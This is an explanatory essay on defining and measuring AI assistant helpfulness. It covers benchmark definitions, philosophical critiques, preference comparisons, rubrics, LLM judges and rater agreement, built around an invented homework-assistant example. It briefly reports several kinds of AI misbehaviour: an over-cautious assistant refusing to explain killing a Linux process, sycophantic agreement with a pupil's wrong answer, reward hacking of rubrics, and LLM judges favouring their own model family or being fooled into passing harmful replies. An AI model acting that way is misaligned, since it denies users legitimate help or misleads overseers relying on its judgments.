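The constitution and the Spec keep nearly everything because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote them to guide behaviour across all uses, and neither is specific enough for two markers to arrive at the same score. An evaluator who wants to score a model against them has to narrow them again. Examples could help with this, but only if they cover cases where facets conflict, such as the pupil at nine in the evening, and not just easy ones like the cupcakes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains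 that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

### Definitions in 445 benchmarks

Most people who build tests for language models write down some definition. *Measuring what Matters* searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" alongside "LLM" or "language model", with a language model helping to screen them. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 benchmarks, of which 78.2 per cent define what they measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of these definitions contested, because the thing being measured has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". About 41 per cent of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore have a widely agreed definition.

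In the review, 53.4 per cent of papers offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted generously, since an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones could qualify. More specific support was rarer, with 35.2 per cent of papers comparing their results with similar benchmarks, 32.4 per cent with human performance and 31.2 per cent with a more realistic setting.

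These figures are softer than their decimals suggest. Second reviewers checked a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement with the first reviewers, averaged over 30 questions, came to .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This statistic subtracts the agreement that random answers would produce:

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where p is the share of answers on which the two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, .524 corresponds to agreement on about 76 per cent of papers, where guessing would give 50. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes judgment, so another panel might well have reported a figure some way from 47.8.

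The collection also leans towards tasks with right answers. Of the benchmarks, 81.3 per cent score at least partly by exact match with a stored answer, and only 13.0 per cent use human ratings. Definitions of helpfulness are probably worse than average, because without a stored answer, designers can leave open what counts as helpful.

### Words without a fixed meaning, and words that conflict

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Empty Signifier Problem* why vague terms are so widely accepted. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term that can unite different groups because it has no fixed content. People object to "alignment with human values" only when somebody has to hire raters and tell them what to look for, and by then a few people have already decided what the term means.

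Kirk and colleagues propose that anyone who collects human feedback should state two choices. The first is whether to ask raters a broad question ("which is better?") or name a specific trait. The second is whether the trait's meaning is prescriptive, where designers write it down and treat disagreement among raters as noise, or descriptive, where raters supply it and their disagreement is part of the finding. OpenAI's WebGPT project was specific and prescriptive, since it named helpfulness and gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions. Kirk and colleagues class the two Anthropic papers as specific and descriptive, which fits Bai's better than Askell's, since Askell and her colleagues wrote a definition. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset may be the oddest case. Its documentation treats Reddit upvotes as signs of helpfulness, though the voters were given no definition of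 it.

The homework team's guidelines and the poll of thirty adults were both specific, but the guidelines were prescriptive and the poll was descriptive. Kirk and colleagues don't rank these options, but they object to leaving the choice unstated, because readers may then take the views of one small group, often crowdworkers in the United States, for everybody's. They also concede that some words need little defining, and cite a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose definition of a horse is that everyone can see what a horse is. People also mostly agree at the extremes. Thirty adults who each meant something different by "helpful" would all mark down a reply full of insults. Leaving a word undefined does the most damage in comparisons between two competent replies, which include nearly every comparison between current models.

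Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that the three words also conflict with one another. An assistant that helps with every request will help with harmful ones, while one that avoids every risk may refuse to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. They also object that treating helpfulness as the opposite of evasiveness reduces helping to doing what the person asked, when a good helper sometimes questions the request. Treating helpfulness this way makes Version B evasive, since it withholds an answer that it could give. This criticism fits later practice better than it fits the 2021 definition, which includes a clause about redirecting ill-informed requests.

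Helpfulness also conflicts with honesty when people like being agreed with. If the pupil insisted that x = 17/3 is right, agreeing with her would feel helpful at that moment. Another question is how long help has to last. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, an earlier version of the same paper, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) distinguish helping once from being helpful consistently, and ask whom the help is for.

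A definition of helpfulness can include harmlessness or leave it out. Askell's version requires that helping do no harm, so a low score may mean either a useless reply or a dangerous one. In BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about safety, helpfulness means the quality, clarity and relevance of a reply, regardless of harm. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues complain that this ignores the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness and gives no guidance on weighing them. That is true, but separate scores at least make the trade-off visible. Huang and colleagues suggest ranking helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by context, with harmlessness first in education and honesty first in medicine. They present the rankings as their own understanding, so a school could reasonably order them differently.

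### Describing and commending at once

Even a definition of helpfulness that everyone agreed on would face a difficulty that a definition of length does not, because "helpful" both describes and evaluates. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams discussed other words that do this, such as "courage", "brutality" and "gratitude", which philosophers now call thick concepts. Someone who calls an act brutal reports roughly what happened and also condemns it. "Wrong" is a thin word because it condemns without describing much, while "long" only describes.

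"Helpful" is a thick concept too, though a milder one than "brutal". People can call a getaway driver helpful to the robbers without approving of him, so the approval the word carries may be relative to somebody's aims. But when a company advertises the more helpful model, or a school looks for the more helpful assistant, the word is a recommendation.

John McDowell and other philosophers doubt that one can split such a word into a description and a stamp of approval, then measure the description. They argue that the things a thick word covers may have no descriptive feature in common, so someone who didn't grasp the word's point couldn't tell which new cases it covers. Helpful replies to a pupil include a hint, a full solution, the single word "yes" and the advice to go to bed. The teacher who objected when a reply got zero for confirming a boy's correct answer was relying on her understanding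 of what helping a pupil is for. The formula also still contains some evaluation, since the raters have to decide whether the pupil "can manage" a next step.

If a definition of helpfulness leaves out the value judgment, it defines something else. Calling Version B more helpful gives a school a reason to buy it, but the school may not care that Version B scores 1.5 points higher for correct diagnosis and a well-judged next step. A team that measures this difference and advertises it as helpfulness is recommending Version B without arguing for it. The team can fix this by stating the value openly, for example that a homework assistant ought to put learning ahead of convenience.

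### The case for a narrower word

Rudolf Carnap gave the classic defence of explication, his term for replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). "Fish" once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, and they could then state many more truths about fish in general, because the remaining animals had far more in common. Carnap thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false, and he gave four requirements for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve in most of the same cases, though it may differ considerably. It should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use; fruitful, meaning that it figures in many general statements; and as simple as the other three requirements permit.

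The team's definition, which uses three indicators and one multiplication, is exact and simple. It is fairly similar to ordinary usage, differing mainly when a pupil just wants to be finished. Its fruitfulness is unknown, because that depends on whether high scores correlate with anything else worth knowing, such as success on the next problem. Defining a helpful reply as a short one would also be exact and simple, but it would not be fruitful, because length supports hardly any general truths about pupils.

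The best argument for narrowing the definition is that everyone who compares two assistants relies on some meaning of "helpful", and an unwritten one is harder to challenge. With a fixed definition, the team can compare this year's version with last year's, and a second school can check the result. A seller who has promised gains in unaided problem-solving can't fall back on customer satisfaction if those gains don't appear. Developers can also check a written text against public opinion, which they couldn't do if nothing were written down. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in places where they differed. The respondents largely agreed with the Spec, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because people readily agree on values in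 general terms.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve a problem about an everyday concept, because it changes the subject. The father could fairly make this complaint, since he asked whether the assistant helps his daughter and got an answer about a formula. A defender of Carnap can reply that "helps" has several meanings, so any definite answer has to pick one. That reply works as long as the father can see which meaning the team picked.

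### The case against

C. Thi Nguyen worries about what happens to people after they adopt a sharper concept. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich, subtle values who enter a setting that offers simplified, usually quantified versions of those values, and who then let the simple versions take over their reasoning. For example, someone takes up exercise for her health but ends up exercising to raise her step count. Nguyen also draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools. Before a national magazine ranked the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because the schools had different missions. Afterward, many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

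The argument holds even if the metric is accurate. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing in every office, so they strip out whatever depends on local knowledge. But a person's values need to fit her own life, and she has to keep adjusting them as she finds out what suits her. If she adopts the institution's version, she stops adjusting, and she may not notice, because a clear number is pleasant to think with.

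In the homework example, the risk falls mainly on the teachers. Suppose the school puts the helpfulness score on a dashboard. In the first term, everyone remembers that it covers only diagnosis and next steps. By the third, a teacher who thinks an anxious pupil needs a complete worked example the night before an exam may hesitate to give one, because such replies score low and the school has come to assume that a low-scoring reply is unhelpful. The team's definition has then changed what the school means by helping, without anyone training a model.

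Nguyen's argument is weakest where people have no rich shared value to lose. A buyer choosing between forty products has only advertisements to go on, and a crude common measure is probably better than those. The argument is strongest in a practice such as teaching, where people already make judgments finer than any score. Carnap's procedure also allows several replacements for one word, each for its own purpose, and value capture begins when one of them displaces the others. So it matters whether the team remembers what its definition left out.

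### The homework definition and its omissions

*Measuring what Matters* recommends that a benchmark's authors give a precise definition, state its scope and what it excludes, and measure its components separately. A definition can also include a negative clause, such as that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The homework team follows this advice, and its invented second draft reads:

> A reply to a pupil's mathematics question is helpful to the degree that it brings the pupil closer to solving problems of the same kind unaided. Stating the answer does not in itself count as helping. If the pupil's work is right and she only wants to know whether it is, a reply that tells her so is fully helpful.

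The last sentence fixes the problem the teacher found. Five of the 200 questions are requests of this kind, and both versions answered all five correctly. Their marks on these rise from 0 to 4, which adds 4 × 5/200 = 0.1 to each average. Version A now averages 1.5 and Version B 3.0, so B's lead is still 1.5 points.

Next the team lists what the definition leaves out and works out how much each omission would have to matter for Version A to be the better version.

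| Omitted | Version it favours | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil's time | A | A price above 0.19 points for each extra minute |
| Pupils who give up before acting on a hint | A | More than half of them giving up |
| The pupil's wish for a full solution | A | More than half wanting one, if withholding it makes a reply worthless |
| Comfort | Probably A | A difference worth more than 1.5 points |
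| What the teacher learns from the homework | B | Nothing, since it adds to B's lead |

The time penalty comes from the father's complaint that a two-minute question becomes a ten-minute lesson. The eight extra minutes cancel Version B's 1.5-point lead if each minute deducts 1.5/8 ≈ 0.19 points. The team also assumes that an abandoned hint scores zero and that no pupils give up on Version A. If a share q of pupils give up on Version B, spread evenly over the questions, its average falls to 3.0 × (1 − q), which is below Version A's 1.5 when q is more than one half.

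None of these looks likely to overturn the decision on its own. Comfort would have to be worth more than a third of the whole scale, or half of all pupils would have to give up. Together they are more likely to overturn it. If 30 per cent of pupils give up, Version B's average is 2.1 and its lead shrinks to 0.6. The remaining 70 per cent still spend eight extra minutes each, or 5.6 minutes averaged over all pupils, so a penalty of 0.6/5.6 = 0.11 points a minute is now enough to put Version A ahead.

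By trying Version B with a few classes, the team can find out how many pupils give up, but no trial can measure what a minute of a fourteen-year-old's evening is worth. At 0.11 points a minute, nine minutes count for about as much as one full point of diagnosis, and the father who complained may think that weight too low.

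## Choosing what to collect: ratings, comparisons, rubrics, behaviour and outcomes

Once the homework team has defined a helpful reply, it has to decide what evidence to collect. It can ask people to rate single replies or choose between two, have someone mark replies against a rubric, log what pupils do after reading a reply, or test pupils later without the assistant. The teachers' marks it has used so far amount to a small rubric. These methods differ in cost and in how much of "helpful" they cover, and with each one, some irrelevant feature tends to raise the score. As before, all the homework figures are invented.

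### Ratings and multi-item scales

The simplest rating is a question such as "How helpful was this reply, from 1 to 5?" It takes a few seconds to answer and measures perceived helpfulness, or how helpful people say the reply was. The girl with the bracket problem can judge whether she followed the reply and whether it saved her time, but she can't yet know whether she will solve the next equation. Her answer also depends on her mood, how friendly the reply sounded, and what she takes a 3 to mean.

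Asking several questions about the same thing reduces random error, because the errors in individual answers partly cancel out. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale of this kind, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which measures how far people feel that an AI system's values, goals and preferences match their own after they have watched it act. The researchers collected 1,429 questionnaire items from 79 publications on related subjects such as teamwork, reworded them to fit any AI system, and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, which left 274. Seven experts then rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the researchers kept the 106 items that averaged above 2.5.

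About 600 people then each saw one of six scenarios, such as a self-driving car or a care robot that enforces health goals against a patient's will, and rated their agreement with all 106 statements. The researchers discarded careless responses and ran a factor analysis on the remaining 518 to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. They found two, which they called Value Understanding (for example, the system "knows why I prefer a certain action") and Value Manifestation (for example, it "led me away from what I wanted", scored in reverse). Fifteen items each belonged clearly to one group. After testing these on new participants, the researchers dropped one that nearly duplicated another and one that fitted its group badly, leaving 13 in the final scale.

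Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of items hangs together. For k items with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The five Value Manifestation items have an alpha of 0.905, which implies an average correlation between items (r) of about 0.66. For three items, the formula gives 3 × 0.66 / (1 + 2 × 0.66) = 0.85, and the researchers' three-item short form reached 0.84. A single question would have a reliability of only about 0.66, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra questions.

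Items can correlate with one another and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers ran further checks. Scores on the two subscales correlated 0.64 and 0.60 with trust in the system, −0.54 and −0.45 with finding it creepy, and hardly at all with a general liking for technology. The scale also distinguished good behaviour from bad. Some participants watched a car wait before turning left, while others watched one take a risk. Some read a travel plan for London, England, while others read one from an assistant that had picked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Value Manifestation scores differed by 0.8 standard deviations between the two cars and by nearly 1 between the two plans.

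The split between the two subscales may come from the wording of the items, though. All five Value Manifestation items are worded negatively and all eight Value Understanding items positively, and the only positively worded candidate for Value Manifestation fitted badly. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which can by itself split a questionnaire's items into two groups. The scenarios moved the two subscales by different amounts, which is some evidence that they measure different things, but a version with mixed wording would be a better test.

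A scale like this would cost the homework team about £0.75 per participant, which is what the researchers paid for a five-minute session with the 13 items. It would show whether pupils feel understood. But two of the items are about whether the system understands things "as a human would" and whether it and the user have similar identities, so an assistant could score higher by chatting like a teenager, without teaching any algebra. The scale also has no norms, so scores are only useful for comparing versions.

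### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

One reason to collect comparisons is that a strict rater and a lenient one may give the same reply a 2 and a 4 yet agree on which of two replies is better. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone who trains models on human feedback uses comparisons and treats ratings as secondary. Anthropic's early studies collected comparisons on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one reply, while other interfaces let raters say that the replies are about equal. Developers usually reduce the answers to a preferred reply and a rejected one.

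To turn wins into scores, they use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each version has a score s, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

Solving for the gap gives sA − sB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If parents choose Version A over Version B in 64 per cent of comparisons, the odds are 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78 and the gap is ln(1.78), or about 0.58. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400, so the same gap is about 100 Elo points. Only gaps have meaning, because adding 1,000 points to both versions changes no prediction, so both versions could be useless whatever their scores.

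The team can also check the model's predictions. If Version B also beats an older version 64 per cent of the time, the odds multiply to 3.16, so Version A should beat the older version in 76 per cent of comparisons.

However, a single score can hide differences between groups of voters. Suppose that 60 per cent of the parents choose by accuracy, like to see the correct answer written out, and pick Version A nine times in ten. The other 40 per cent choose by warmth, prefer Version B's patient tone, and pick Version A one time in four. Version A's overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points in the model. But the gap is 382 points in Version A's favour for the first group and 191 points in Version B's favour for the second, so the 100-point gap describes neither group. If only 30 per cent of the parents had chosen by accuracy, Version A would have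 won 44.5 per cent of the time and come second, even though neither assistant had changed.

With three versions, the score can be wrong about every pairing. Suppose a third of the voters rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, but Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every pairing.

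A comparison can reflect anything the rater notices and cares about. Lambert lists the many things that get combined into one number, from helpfulness and honesty to tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the design of the interface. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post that draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that scores for helpfulness and harmfulness share no common scale, so a 3 on one and a 2 on the other can't be traded off. The post recommends asking which reply is better with respect to one named consideration, which helps a little. Its example, benefit to humanity, is too vague to help a rater much, but the homework team could ask, "Which reply will better prepare this pupil for the next equation?"

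A single comparison costs little to collect because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one, but a whole collection project is often expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with much of the early work thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle the instructions.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into criteria, some of them desirable and some undesirable, and gives each a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

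R = [ Σ w·g (positive criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative criteria) ] / Σ |w| (all criteria),

where w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 if the criterion is true of the reply and 0 if it isn't. A reply earns points for having the desirable properties and for avoiding the undesirable ones. Here is how Version A's worked solution to the bracket problem scores on a rubric written for that question.

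| Criterion | Weight | True of the reply? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket | +5 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Refers to the pupil's own line, 3x + 4 | +3 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Leaves her a step that she can manage | +4 | No | 0 of 4 |
| Gives the final answer before she has tried again | −4 | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| Contains a mathematical error | −8 | No | 8 of 8 |

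The score is 13/24 = 0.54, but an empty reply would score 12/24 = 0.50 just for avoiding mistakes. A common alternative subtracts points for negative criteria and divides by the positive points available. Version A's reply then scores (5 − 4)/12 = 0.08 and the empty reply scores 0. The two rules put replies to any single question in the same order, but they can rank versions differently when scores are averaged over 200 questions with different weights. A published rubric score should therefore come with its scoring rule.

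HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies the subtracting rule on a large scale. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. HealthBench weights its criteria from −10 to +10 and lets strength on one make up for weakness on another. The Chinese benchmark has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit for meeting fewer than 10. The homework formula, c × (d + s), is strict in a similar way.

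Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement was much more common when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, problems that better questions could fix, but no more common when the medicine was uncertain. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, also criticises HealthBench's weights for the criteria, because physicians set them by hand without a transparent reason for ranking one criterion over another.

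A rubric's main attraction is that it shows why a reply scored badly, but it covers only what its writers anticipated. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to HealthBench questions, inserted one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the original rubric. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the damaged version 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Clinicians who checked a sample judged in 80.3 per cent of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, probably because a rubric writer can't list every dose that a model might get wrong.

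Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. Where the rubric had given equal scores, this caught about 78 per cent of the inserted errors (0.887 × 0.875). But it also flagged something in 55.3 per cent of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were right.

Length is the irrelevant feature that most often raises rubric scores, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) corrects HealthBench scores for this. The company ran several models at different levels of verbosity and now deducts 2.99 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 50.8 with answers averaging 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724. After the correction both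 score 49.6, so length accounts for the entire difference. The correction is a little crude, because some questions need long answers.

Good rubrics need a lot of expert time. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company. The homework team could probably write one general rubric in a week, but writing a separate rubric for each of its 200 questions would take much longer.

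### What people do with a reply

Software can record what users do without asking them anything, so behavioural data costs very little to collect once the logging works. The thumbs-up button is halfway between a rating and a behaviour, and Lambert calls it a single bit of information. Few people press it, which is a bigger problem than its coarseness. If 5 per cent of pupils vote and 80 per cent of the votes are positive, the share of all pupils who were satisfied could be anywhere between 4 and 99 per cent.

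Accepting a suggestion is stronger evidence because the user then has to work with it. Copilot Arena, an add-on for a code editor, offers a programmer two completions from different models and inserts the one the programmer picks. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices as a record of what developers prefer in their own work, where they know the project and their colleagues' habits. It also cites a finding that developers accept only about a quarter of GitHub's automatic completions, so they do choose which ones to accept.

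Hegemann and colleagues point out that such logs record what users do but can't show why. People also accept bad suggestions, so researchers who study decision support look separately at cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. A person who accepts 90 per cent of the advice in both cases is relying on the system blindly, but an overall acceptance rate of 90 per cent would look like success.

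The usual signals work badly for the homework assistant. Version A's replies contain a solution to copy and Version B's don't, so a count of copied text would favour Version A regardless of what either version taught. A pupil may return the next evening because the assistant helped her or because she still can't expand a bracket. Convenience affects these signals but is irrelevant to what they are meant to measure. Logs are much better for noticing changes. If the share of pupils who leave after one hint doubles in a week, something has probably gone wrong.

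### A later test without the assistant

The team's definition refers to solving problems unaided, so the most direct evidence would come from watching pupils try. The team would randomly assign pupils to Version A or Version B, let them use it for a few weeks, and then give them all the same test with the assistant switched off. Without random assignment, keen pupils might choose one version more often, and the results would then reflect their keenness. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates the difference in realised benefit, meaning how much better off the pupils are.

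This takes far more people than the other methods. A standard rule of thumb for a trial with a good chance of detecting a real difference is

n = 16 / d²,

where n is the number of pupils in each group and d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations of the test score. A difference of 0.2 needs 16 / 0.04 = 400 pupils per group, and one of 0.1 needs 1,600. If the team assigns whole classes instead of individual pupils it needs more still, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do alike.

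A later test measures the learning that ratings and comparisons miss, but it leaves out comfort and the father's concern about his daughter's evenings. If Version B's practice questions happen to look like the test questions, its pupils will also score higher without knowing more algebra. The team can guard against this by including some problems in an unfamiliar form. It should also test the pupils who stopped using the assistant, since leaving them out would inflate the average score of whichever version drove weaker pupils away.

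### LLM judges as substitute raters

An LLM judge can replace a human in giving ratings, making comparisons or applying a rubric, and it can score thousands of replies overnight. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that an LLM could also fill in their scale on a user's behalf, though nobody knows yet whether its answers would match the user's.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before checking what their scores mean. The usual evidence for the judges is that their scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings are often poor evidence themselves. In SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries often used for this comparison, human annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies gave LLM judges other definitions of fluency or none at all, used scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100,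 and showed the summaries one at a time or in pairs. One prompt described the lowest mark as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Even a high correlation between such different measurements is hard to interpret.

Chehbouni and colleagues also doubt that judges follow their instructions. Studies they review found judges substituting their own reading of a criterion, confusing fluency with relevance, and favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from models of their own family. In one study of judges that screen for safety, small changes to the text made a judge classify up to 100 per cent of harmful replies as harmless. They also object that the price of using judges leaves out the energy they use and the paid work they take from crowdworkers, though this bears more on whether to use judges than on what their scores mean.

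Mittal and colleagues measured how well judges predict real choices. Their method, TRACE, gave 13 judges about 500 pairs of replies from each of three settings: code completion, requests to edit code, and chat about programming. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Among verdicts that stayed the same, the best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice 68, 56 and 67 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. These figures overstate the judges' accuracy because they leave out pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order. The best judge in chat matched the developer on only 24 per cent of all pairs, which implies that it gave a usable and consistent verdict on little more than a third of them.

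TRACE also shows where the judges went wrong. It used a language model to compare the two replies in each pair on a list of criteria. It then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, to estimate the weight of each criterion. Eight criteria had clearly different weights for developers and judges. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanation and less to details specific to the problem. In completions and edits, they undervalued clear, explicit code.

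Human annotators did not always match the developer's choice either. Their majority did so for 83, 67 and 70 per cent of the 30 pairs they judged from each setting. The 67 per cent figure is only 20 pairs out of 30, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Editing preferences may be hard for anyone else to predict. The model judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

Judges do much better when they only have to check whether a reply contains a particular thing. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared cheaper and stronger judges with the majority vote of three leading language models on medical criteria. Those three models agreed with human graders about as well as people usually agree with one another. GPT-5 agreed with the vote 92.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini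 82.9 per cent. A smaller open model agreed only 61.9 per cent of the time, mostly because it marked unmet criteria as met. Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria also narrow the gap between strong and weak judges, since the judge needs less knowledge of its own.

An AI grader may hide mistakes that it shares with the model it grades, warns Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI research at a New York medical school, in HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*. The homework team can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different developer and having teachers mark a random sample of the same replies. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves see good uses for judges, such as long interactive evaluations that people could not staff and material too distressing for human raters. A judge that applies the team's three indicators would be a sensible way to mark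 every reply the assistant sends. If the judge were asked only which reply a pupil would find more helpful, it would have to guess her reasons, much as the judges in TRACE had to guess the developers' reasons.

### Matching the instrument to the purpose

The best choice depends on the claim the score is meant to support. The homework team wants to claim that one version helps pupils more, so its teachers' marks are a reasonable first filter, and a later test is worth running before the team makes any public promise about learning.

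| Purpose | Instrument | Main cost | What can raise the score for no good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how pupils felt about the replies | Ratings, with several items if much depends on them | A few minutes per pupil | Friendliness, mood |
| Rank several versions on open-ended requests | Pairwise comparisons, reported by group of voter | Many votes from the right people | Length, tone, the mix of voters |
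| Find out what is wrong with a reply | Rubric with criteria specific to the question | Expert time for each question | Length, and errors that no criterion covers |
| Notice problems after release | Behavioural logs | Very little once the logging works | Convenience, habit |
| Claim that pupils learn more | Later test without the assistant | Weeks, and hundreds of pupils | Test questions that resemble the practice |
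| Mark every reply against narrow criteria | LLM judge, checked against a sample marked by people | Computing, plus the human sample | Position, length, resemblance to the judge's own style |

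## Checking that raters are consistent and mean the same thing

Almost every instrument for measuring helpfulness relies on human judgment, and even an LLM judge needs a sample that people have marked. The homework team has marks from three retired teachers, but doesn't know whether the teachers would give the same marks next month or mean the same thing by them. It can test each rater's consistency by repeating an item, rewording it, and swapping the order of two replies, and it can compare groups of raters to test whether they interpret the question the same way. The homework figures are again invented.

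### Asking the same rater again

Suppose the team shows one teacher 100 pairs of replies and asks which reply in each pair is more helpful. Three weeks later it shows her the same pairs, and she makes the same choice 70 times. That sounds respectable, but someone who tossed a coin on both occasions would agree with herself about 50 times. Like the Brennan–Prediger statistic that the benchmark reviewers used, Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance. But it works out the chance agreement from how often the rater actually chose each answer:

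κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of answers match and p_e is the share that would match if the two sets were unrelated. If the teacher chose each version half the time on both occasions, p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

Now suppose she chose Version B 80 times on each occasion and again matched herself 70 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ falls to 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.06, so she has done hardly better than chance. (The Brennan–Prediger statistic would give 0.4 both times.)

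The formula works equally well for two teachers who each judge the same items once. But it doesn't suit the team's main data, because three teachers gave marks from 0 to 4, and a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) explains that Fleiss's kappa suits three or more raters who sort items into unordered categories, while Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales and missing marks. The team should therefore use alpha. Caban also examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected agreement. He picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field could be lower.

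Many researchers call a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial". These labels come from behavioural science, and Caban argues that they have no special authority in other fields. He suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system goes into use, but these thresholds are also conventions. The teacher's 0.4 is also imprecise, because with 100 pairs the margin of error is about ±0.18.

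Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items should be repeats of earlier ones, shown at least 20 items after the original. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Each teacher marked 400 replies, so 20 repeats would add 5 per cent to her work. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who marks at random, but a teacher who gives the same mark again on 70 per cent of them could easily have scored 60 or 80 per cent on a different 20.

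A rewording must not change the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a matching pair, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second wording adds a criterion. Swapping the order of the versions checks whether raters favour a position on the screen. If the team always displays Version B on the right, a preference for the right-hand side will look like a preference for Version B. Randomising the sides removes this bias from the average.

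In people the position effect can be quite small. The evidence comes from a follow-up to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them two years later to compare four models side by side. The model on the far right came top 28.6 per cent of the time, where an unbiased group would give 25. (GPT-4o, when it played the part of the same participants and held the conversations itself, put the first model top 44.9 per cent of the time and the last 7.2 per cent.)

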